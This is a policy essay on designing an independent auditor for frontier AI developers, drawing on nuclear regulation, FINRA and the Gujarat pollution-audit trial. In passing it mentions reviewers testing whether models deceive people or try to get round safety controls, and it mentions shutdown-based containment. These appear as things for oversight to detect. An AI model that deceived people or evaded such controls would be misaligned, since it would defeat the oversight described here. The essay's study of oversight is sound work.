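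Some of their reasons are sensible. INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and many start-ups plan small ones of a different design. Aalo said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee such reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, was less flattering. He said that a young business questions any expense that doesn't directly help it make money, and that newcomers haven't yet seen INPO make a plant more productive. Place told Gallier that developers also want to protect their designs, so INPO was negotiating non-disclosure agreements before it could talk to some of them.

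INPO has tried to persuade newcomers to join. By April it had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies, and it invites newcomers to a committee that advises on how to adapt its methods. Insurance may prove more effective, since insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. For now, INPO cannot make a start-up join, even though an accident at one could damage the whole industry.

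### WANO

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, nuclear operators extended peer review across borders through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four regional centres, and its full plant reviews also serve as WANO reviews. The centre's members include operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China.

Companies from rival countries can therefore inspect one another's plants, which is encouraging for AI, but politics still limits this cooperation. According to Gallier's interview, several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine. INPO says American export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO. An AI equivalent would probably face tighter limits, because the United States already uses export controls on AI models.

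### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA began work in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Governments gave it two jobs: to spread the benefits of nuclear power and to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Member states fund it through assessed and voluntary contributions.

IAEA inspectors can enter a country only under an agreement with its government. Under the standard agreement for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the government declares all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the accounts. Inspectors weigh and sample material, seal containers and leave cameras between visits. They worry most about a missing "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections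 only at civilian sites they choose to offer.

The IAEA can't punish anyone. Its director general reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. Any permanent member of the council can veto action.

The IAEA has been better at counting declared material than at finding secret programmes or stopping a determined state. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, with wider access and more sampling, but signing was voluntary. The checks worked in North Korea, where the IAEA's analysis showed in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. The board referred the case to the Security Council the following year, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty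 in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### An IAEA for AI

Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an AI agency of this type in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the more detailed versions. In it, an International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes. It would first run evaluations, then develop safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them, and eventually inspect data centres. A second agreement would give each advanced chip an identity number and track its movements. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import such chips.

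Belfield's agency, like the IAEA, would both spread the technology's benefits and police its dangers. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission to separate those two roles, but combining them may be necessary to persuade countries without frontier developers to take part.

The comparison depends on whether AI has anything like plutonium, a scarce physical material that inspectors can count. Belfield thinks advanced chips are similar enough. Many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield admits that this concentration would matter much less if developers found ways to train powerful models with fewer chips, or with chips scattered over many sites.

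Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found many doubts about using nuclear oversight as a model for AI. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Software spreads easily, and once a company has released a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training, a problem with no nuclear parallel. AI also develops faster than international institutions usually act, and private companies control much more of it than they did of early nuclear technology. Some of the reviewed authors are more hopeful. One argued that if inspectors concentrated on chips and prepared their methods early, they could reduce the problem to a size that nuclear arms control has handled before.

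Counting chips would help with one of the two jobs people want an AI auditor to do. It could provide evidence that companies had slowed down, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want, because very large training runs need many chips. But it couldn't show whether a finished model is safe, so nobody could have used a list of Anthropic's hardware to check the company's August claim.

### How far the rest of the analogy holds

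INPO is the more tempting model for national audits because the industry could start one without a treaty or a new law. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and concludes that voluntary industry schemes can serve an important function in frontier AI. Its advice is partly addressed to the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023. The Forum shares information and supports research, but to become an AI version of INPO it would also have to send inspectors to its members and grade them, which it doesn't do now.

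The number of large AI developers is small enough for a body like INPO. Belfield reckoned that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, fewer than INPO's 22 members. Their chief executives could meet as one group, but it is less clear that all of them would attend. INPO's members operate in one country under one regulator, while the companies in the AI Safety Index come from the United States, China and France, and some did not respond to its survey.

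Competition would also make the session before chief executives much more awkward. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping a utility in another state. Some now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information. AI developers compete for the same customers, and the details of a safety problem may reveal how a model works. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic redacted the kind of information that utilities share with one another through INPO. An AI body could let independent auditors see everything and show rival developers only the rating and the lesson.

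Shared reputation is weaker still. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, but that companies racing for market share have too little reason to prevent it. Trout would have the law require insurance against catastrophes and encourage developers to form a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's NEIL, which Trout doesn't expect them to do unprompted. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so has an interest in the proposal.

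The incidents of summer 2026 produced some sense of common danger, as the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" showed, but they did not halt the industry's growth the way Three Mile Island halted the building of reactors. A developer may also hope to win customers from a rival that has had an accident. AI companies resemble the reactor start-ups more than the utilities that founded INPO, because they are young, protective of their designs and unsure that inspection will benefit them. A voluntary AI body should expect some important developers to stay out.

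The lack of a settled standard for AI audits is a serious gap, but it would not affect every part of an INPO-style review. Engineers have long-established codes for welds and valves, and the NRC can inspect against detailed rules, while Hatz notes that AI regulators would face opaque systems and safety goals that may be ambiguous. But INPO also examines how people behave, and much of that work could be applied to AI developers now. Even without an agreed theory of how to make a model safe, a team visiting OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in could have asked who received warnings about a model's behaviour, who was allowed to stop a test, and when someone had last stopped one.

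AI developers' systems also change far more often than power plants do. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so a visit every two years can find most of what matters. AI audits go out of date much faster, as Brundage and colleagues warned. Even INPO no longer relies on visits alone. An AI body would have to begin with continuous monitoring and use its visits to check that the data were complete.

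## Choosing the legal form of the body

INPO can embarrass a chief executive and raise a utility's insurance premiums, but it can't force a start-up to join. The NRC has authority over every operator, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without its licence. An AI body's legal form will likewise determine who has to create it, who can dismiss its leaders and whether a developer can refuse an audit.

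The body could take one of four legal forms. Congress could create a federal commission like the NRC, or require developers to join a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds and a government agency supervises. Developers and outside experts could set up a non-profit without waiting for Congress, or governments could found an international agency.

The heads of three leading developers disagree about which form the body should take. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a supervised industry body, and Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international body. All three want outsiders to examine the most powerful models before they are released to the public.

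### A federal commission

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called in September for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Under the plan Khanna (2026) posted online, a developer would need a certificate that it could contain a model. Containment would include a way to shut the model down and a rule against the model rewriting itself without human permission. Releasing a model without a certificate would be a crime. Later that month Khanna was preparing a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*).

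Cass Sunstein (2026), a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposed a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. He argued that a group deliberates more than a single head and hears more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Courts could review its decisions. Sunstein called these notes tentative and left open whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether it should license them. Licensing would make the commission resemble the NRC, whereas without it developers could build and release models first and answer to the commission afterwards.

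Amodei's version sits at the stronger end, since his agency could block a release from its first day.

A major advantage of a commission is that developers cannot opt out. More than a dozen civil-society groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, made a related argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards, and for audits to be compulsory and independent. They wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow, and the summer's incidents support this.

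An auditing body needs enough staff to use its legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government's testing institute, CAISSI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISSI missed a deadline. If CAISSI lacked the capacity to keep up, models could be released without a completed evaluation. The paper also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, officials might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors.

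### Who can dismiss the commissioners

Until this year, independence from the president was a major reason to choose a commission over an ordinary government department. Congress could bar the president from dismissing commissioners without a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld such protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

On June 29, 2026, the court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC uses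 executive power when it makes binding regulations, judges cases against companies or sues them in federal court.

Sunstein's commission would do at least the first of these, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will. Sunstein thinks Congress probably could not make the commission independent, but he does not rule it out.

On the same day as the ruling, the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concluded in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling more cautiously, noting that the court decided only the FTC's case and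 left open whether the president can directly dismiss officials below the top level. A designer might use that opening to protect a commission's chief inspector, but doing so would be risky.

The NRC was losing independence before the ruling. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rule-making and directed the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation limits. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. Anyone who proposes "an NRC for AI" should say whether they mean the agency as Congress designed it in 1974 or as it exists now.

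Congress can still constrain a president by requiring Senate approval of commissioners, a quorum before the commission acts, or more than a bare majority for important votes. On most commissions the president's party holds a majority of one, so the last rule would give a member from the other party a say, but the president can now dismiss that member. A president who opposes an AI watchdog could also use the quorum rule to disable it, by dismissing enough commissioners that it can no longer act.

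Sunstein suggests the president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, and President Trump has shown little interest in sharing control. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted his view that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

An advantage of presidential control is that voters can hold a president responsible for a decision to halt a major industry's products, which they can't do with a commissioner. But a president would also be strongly tempted to pressure the auditors, whether to win a race with China or out of dislike for a developer's chief executive.

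### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

The usual model for a self-regulatory organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, writes on the legal site Lawfare that every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities (*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, 2026). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees give it an annual budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's.

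FINRA writes detailed rules, examines its members and punishes those that break the rules, with penalties up to a permanent ban from the business. Small rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

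Hassabis brought the idea to wide attention on July 14, 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a Standards Body for frontier AI that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee.

The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not others could download it. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The Standards Body would revise the benchmarks regularly, so a model that was Frontier-class one year might not be the next.

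At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safety controls. On national security, they would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government research centres that include the nuclear weapons laboratories. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but in time the Standards Body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

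Once the procedure had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before release in the United States. Hassabis added that the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. That would give the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" part of what they asked for.

The voluntary stage would make the body quick to start, but it would add less than it seems to. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a presidential order in June had already asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The new elements are the permanent staff, the industry money and the move to compulsion, but Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the procedure was ready to become compulsory. Congress requires brokers by law to join FINRA, and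 an AI body would very probably need a law too.

A more serious gap is that the review starts only when a model is nearly ready for release, so it would have missed the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to keep strong security, vet key staff and fund safety research properly, but his plan as written does not give the Standards Body the job of checking that they do, which makes it more a tester than an auditor.

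Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who rarely agree, all praised the plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Such broad support would make the body easier to launch. It may also be a sign that the plan favours the largest developers, which, as Axios pointed out, already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process.

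Thomas had made a tougher proposal in April. Congress would set up a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join the self-regulatory organisation. Size would be measured by factors such as computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would designate the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation. The forum is an industry group that includes every major frontier developer except Musk's xAI.

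In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, the developer must make the model safer or hold it back. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and fine the company. If the Forum fails to act, the supervising agency can sue.

Compulsion is central to the argument because a careful developer doesn't lose ground when its rivals must do the same work. Competitors who privately agree to delay products also risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate standards of conduct among rival firms without that risk because Congress wrote its structure into law, and that an AI body could do the same.

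Thomas underestimates how much the differences between AI and finance matter. An AI body might have a dozen members instead of 3,000, each with great political influence. Thomas thinks the smaller number also makes members easier to watch, since a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But regulators already know which companies build frontier models, and a short membership list doesn't solve their trouble finding out what happens inside those companies.

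In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former government AI officials and a colleague raise another difference. No FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, but an AI body would soon find some. With early access to every developer's models, it would become one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. It would need close ties to the security agencies for protection, but those agencies could end up running it. The article recommends dividing the work from the start into writing safety specifications, building testing tools and carrying out evaluations. AI companies could pay for the tools but not for the specifications.

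### How much public power a private body can hold

FINRA's own legal position is less settled than these plans suggest. It is a private corporation that can put a firm out of business, and under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to private parties unless a public authority stays in control.

Two coal cases show how much regulatory power Congress can give private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of an industry's producers and miners set working hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them.

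Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA was trying to expel, used the doctrine to challenge FINRA. Expulsions took effect immediately, so a firm could collapse before the SEC reviewed its case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably win on this point, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court described its ruling as narrow and refused Alpine's request to stop FINRA's proceedings altogether. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

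An AI audit body could probably examine developers, propose rules and publish findings without much legal risk. Imposing severe penalties would be riskier, and an order to withdraw a model might have to wait until a government agency had reviewed it. For this reason, Thomas gives the supervising agency the final say over both rules and penalties. The agency would also need emergency powers of its own, because there may not be time for a review when a model is dangerous.

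That solution brings back the problem raised by *Trump v. Slaughter*. A private body is legally safer if a government agency controls it closely, but the president now probably controls the agency. Thomas wrote two months before the ruling, when it was still possible that a supervising agency would keep some independence.

Even so, a self-regulatory organisation would give auditors some protection from the president, more than an FTC commissioner now has. The SEC can remove a FINRA director or officer only after a hearing and for serious misconduct, such as wilfully breaking the law or failing to enforce the rules without good reason. A president who wanted to punish an AI auditor would have to work through the supervising agency and give it grounds to act.

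A designer could lose this advantage by giving the government too large a role in appointments. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, as a private non-profit, but had the SEC appoint its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court made its members easier to dismiss. If federal officials choose the leaders of an AI body and the body wields public power, a court may well treat those leaders as federal officials, whatever the founding documents call them.

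### A non-profit consortium or standards board

A body with no public power avoids most of these problems. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2023) proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators. It argued that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that nobody was coordinating their work, and that they faced the wrong incentives. The consortium would organise the testing of frontier systems and help coordinate a response when tests revealed a danger.

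*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) calls for a permanent board to write and update the standards that auditors apply. It argues that publishing standards without such a board could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and companies would ignore them. Such a board could supply the outside standard that METR's review of Anthropic lacked.

Gadinis gives the most developed account of how such a board could become powerful. He starts from the controls that companies already have. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and after one review it refused to allow real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, the companies lack both an independent check that they followed their own procedures and a written standard for the checker to use.

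His model is accounting, where professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The committee was "a club" for 25 years, until the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who cut ties with their firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but has had no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards. The United States has its own similar private board.

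No president can fire the members of a private board, and experts could start one next month. But the history of accounting shows that a private board depends heavily on governments. The accounting committee reformed because it wanted something from the SEC, and its standards became compulsory because states adopted them. An AI board would have to find its own adopters, which might include California, which registered private AI inspectors in September, as well as large customers and insurers.

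Accountants also had a long-established practice to codify. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of frontier assessment, partly because models become too capable for the benchmarks. An AI standards board would have to develop much of the method while writing the standard. Inspectors would also need access to developers to apply it. A consortium could employ those inspectors, as INPO does, but only its members would have to let them in.

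### An international agency

Under all three forms so far, a foreign developer could ignore the body unless it wanted American customers. Altman, writing in the Financial Times, proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies as well as safety standards. According to Axios, the forum would secure compliance by controlling access to frontier models and to markets. Anthropic's call in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development would also seem to require an international body, since somebody would have to confirm that every company had paused.

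Altman's forum would certify companies directly, whereas the IAEA deals with governments. The IAEA can only report a violator to the UN Security Council, but countries in the forum could refuse to supply models to a country that broke the rules, or bar its companies from selling in their markets.

That threat works only while the best models come from member countries. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A country shut out of American models could turn to Chinese ones. Without China, Altman's forum would therefore cover only part of the frontier, but China has no obvious reason to join a body that the United States leads.

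An international agency would be the best protected from any one president, because member governments would choose its leaders jointly. It would also be the slowest to create, since even the IAEA took four years to open. Hassabis would begin with an American body, which he hopes would be a starting point for shared international standards. Sunstein would let his commission work with its counterparts abroad but does not propose an international agency.

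### The four forms side by side

| | Federal commission | Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Non-profit consortium or standards board | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Congress | Industry and government for a voluntary version; Congress for a compulsory one | Developers, experts or donors | Governments, by treaty or other agreement |
| Who can dismiss its leaders | The president, almost certainly at will | Its own board; also the supervising agency for serious misconduct, if the law follows FINRA's | Its own board or a parent foundation | Member governments acting together |
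| Must developers join? | Yes | Not at first under Hassabis's plan; yes under Thomas's | No, unless a law, customer or insurer requires it | Only if their own governments require it |
| Main argument for it | It can compel every developer in its jurisdiction | It combines industry pay and expertise with binding rules | It can start soon, and no president controls it | It could cover rival countries |
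| Main argument against it | It is exposed to political pressure and needs a new law | Members have great influence, and severe penalties need government review | It has no right of entry | It would take years, and major powers may stay out |

No legal form is clearly best, so splitting the work is probably sensible. A non-profit could write the standard and carry out the audits. Congress could require frontier developers to admit the non-profit's auditors, and leave rules and penalties to a federal agency. The president could then dismiss the officials who act on a finding, but not the auditors who made it. The non-profit would hold little public power, which should reduce the risk of a challenge like Alpine's. American nuclear power already works roughly this way. INPO inspects and the NRC enforces, although no law requires companies to admit INPO.

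The weak point is enforcement, since a president could tell the agency to ignore a damning audit. If the non-profit had the right to publish its audits, the public would at least know about them.

### Where the federal plans stand

The Trump administration came closest to the self-regulatory form. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The plan was partly a response to anger at officials' restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both companies had called excessive. Wall Street and Silicon Valley also wanted a larger part in setting the standards. The plan had reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but not Trump. Claims Journal reported that it was still unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what role the SEC would play. In September, Gadinis described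 a version that would report to a Treasury official instead, which would bring the regulator closer to the president's cabinet.

The administration also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

By mid-September the politics had turned against any regulator. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police". Senate Republican leader John Thune was working on a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but doubted that it would advance. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to then turn some of them into law.

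Other members of Congress preferred to use existing departments. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, while one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. A president has always been able to dismiss those departments' heads, so neither bill would create an independent overseer. According to Gadinis, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency existed, but the president could dismiss its head too. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

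On September 29 the White House settled for a promise from companies when the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and make sure problems are fixed.

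The accord makes outside audit an expected part of running a frontier developer, and Musk's xAI signed it despite staying out of the Frontier Model Forum. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could be the start of a self-regulatory organisation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and no standing body. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets it as Washington's formal adoption of industry self-regulation. The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

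Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Supporters of a commission or a compulsory self-regulatory organisation will have to reintroduce their bills under a president who has said that AI companies should police themselves.

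## Choosing and paying the auditors

A standing body can audit developers with its own staff, assign outside firms to do it, or let developers hire auditors from an approved list. Developers will probably supply most of the money in all three cases, as utilities do for INPO. A developer could use that money to get a more favourable verdict.

### Why auditors go easy on clients

In most industries the audited company chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. When the company is an AI developer, this arrangement is called developer-pays. An auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's fee to a competitor, while one known for leniency attracts clients. These incentives favour leniency even when nobody takes a bribe. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists who think that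 auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

Credit ratings are the best-known example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many bundles with top ratings later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of these agencies. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

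Scandals have rarely changed who hires auditors. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to clients. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

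### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors.

Since 1996, a court order had required many polluting plants in Gujarat to have a yearly outside audit. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could disqualify those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and competition had pushed prices very low. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors almost certainly reported measurements they had not taken.

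The trial covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. In 2009 the researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
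2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

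Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and put 73% of them just below it, but the colleges found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

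The new rules cut that rate by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly for plants under the new ones, so the reform changed how firms behaved and didn't just attract better ones. It did not end false reporting, since auditors still put too many particulate readings just under the limit.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

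The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

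Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures tentative.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing.

This uncertainty matters because Gujarat adopted only part of the package, and the trial gives no evidence that the reduced version works. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator still had not introduced on-site rechecks. Duflo and colleagues had warned that, without rechecks,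 plants could easily undermine higher fees by paying auditors on the side.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest could easily arise in AI audits. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists in every market for outside audits, and the Gujarat auditors gave in to it despite rules on rotation and disqualification much like those in some AI proposals. The trial is good evidence that such rules are not enough while the client hires the auditor.

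The rechecks are harder to copy, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether Anthropic's risk from automated research is low, whereas laboratories that measure the same chimney can compare numbers. An AI body could still recheck the parts of an audit that have a definite answer, for example by rerunning a sample of evaluations or confirming that the auditor had seen the records a report relies on. Paying a bonus for accuracy would be a mistake on questions of judgement, because auditors would learn to guess what the second team would say.

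AI also has far fewer auditors to assign. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat trial, while perhaps a handful of organisations could audit a frontier developer today. A random draw from three organisations would be fairly predictable, but it would still prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor it dislikes.

Frontier AI auditors also need much longer to learn about a client than the auditors in Gujarat, who spent about a day at a plant on each of three yearly visits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to put a lot of work into understanding the company, as in financial auditing. For AI, two or three years seems a sensible starting point.

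A small market may have one advantage, since a few well-known auditors each have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but note that in the United States even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

Honest reports may not change much if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's plants faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. A voluntary AI body would have no comparable power, so a designer should not expect randomly assigning auditors to make developers safer on its own.

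### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

The most popular AI auditing proposal in American politics would keep developers as the auditors' clients. The state would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers. The government would set the level of safety, and competing IVOs would work out how to test for it.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Hadfield would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that submit to a private body would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that customers do by misusing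 their models. The government could license any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

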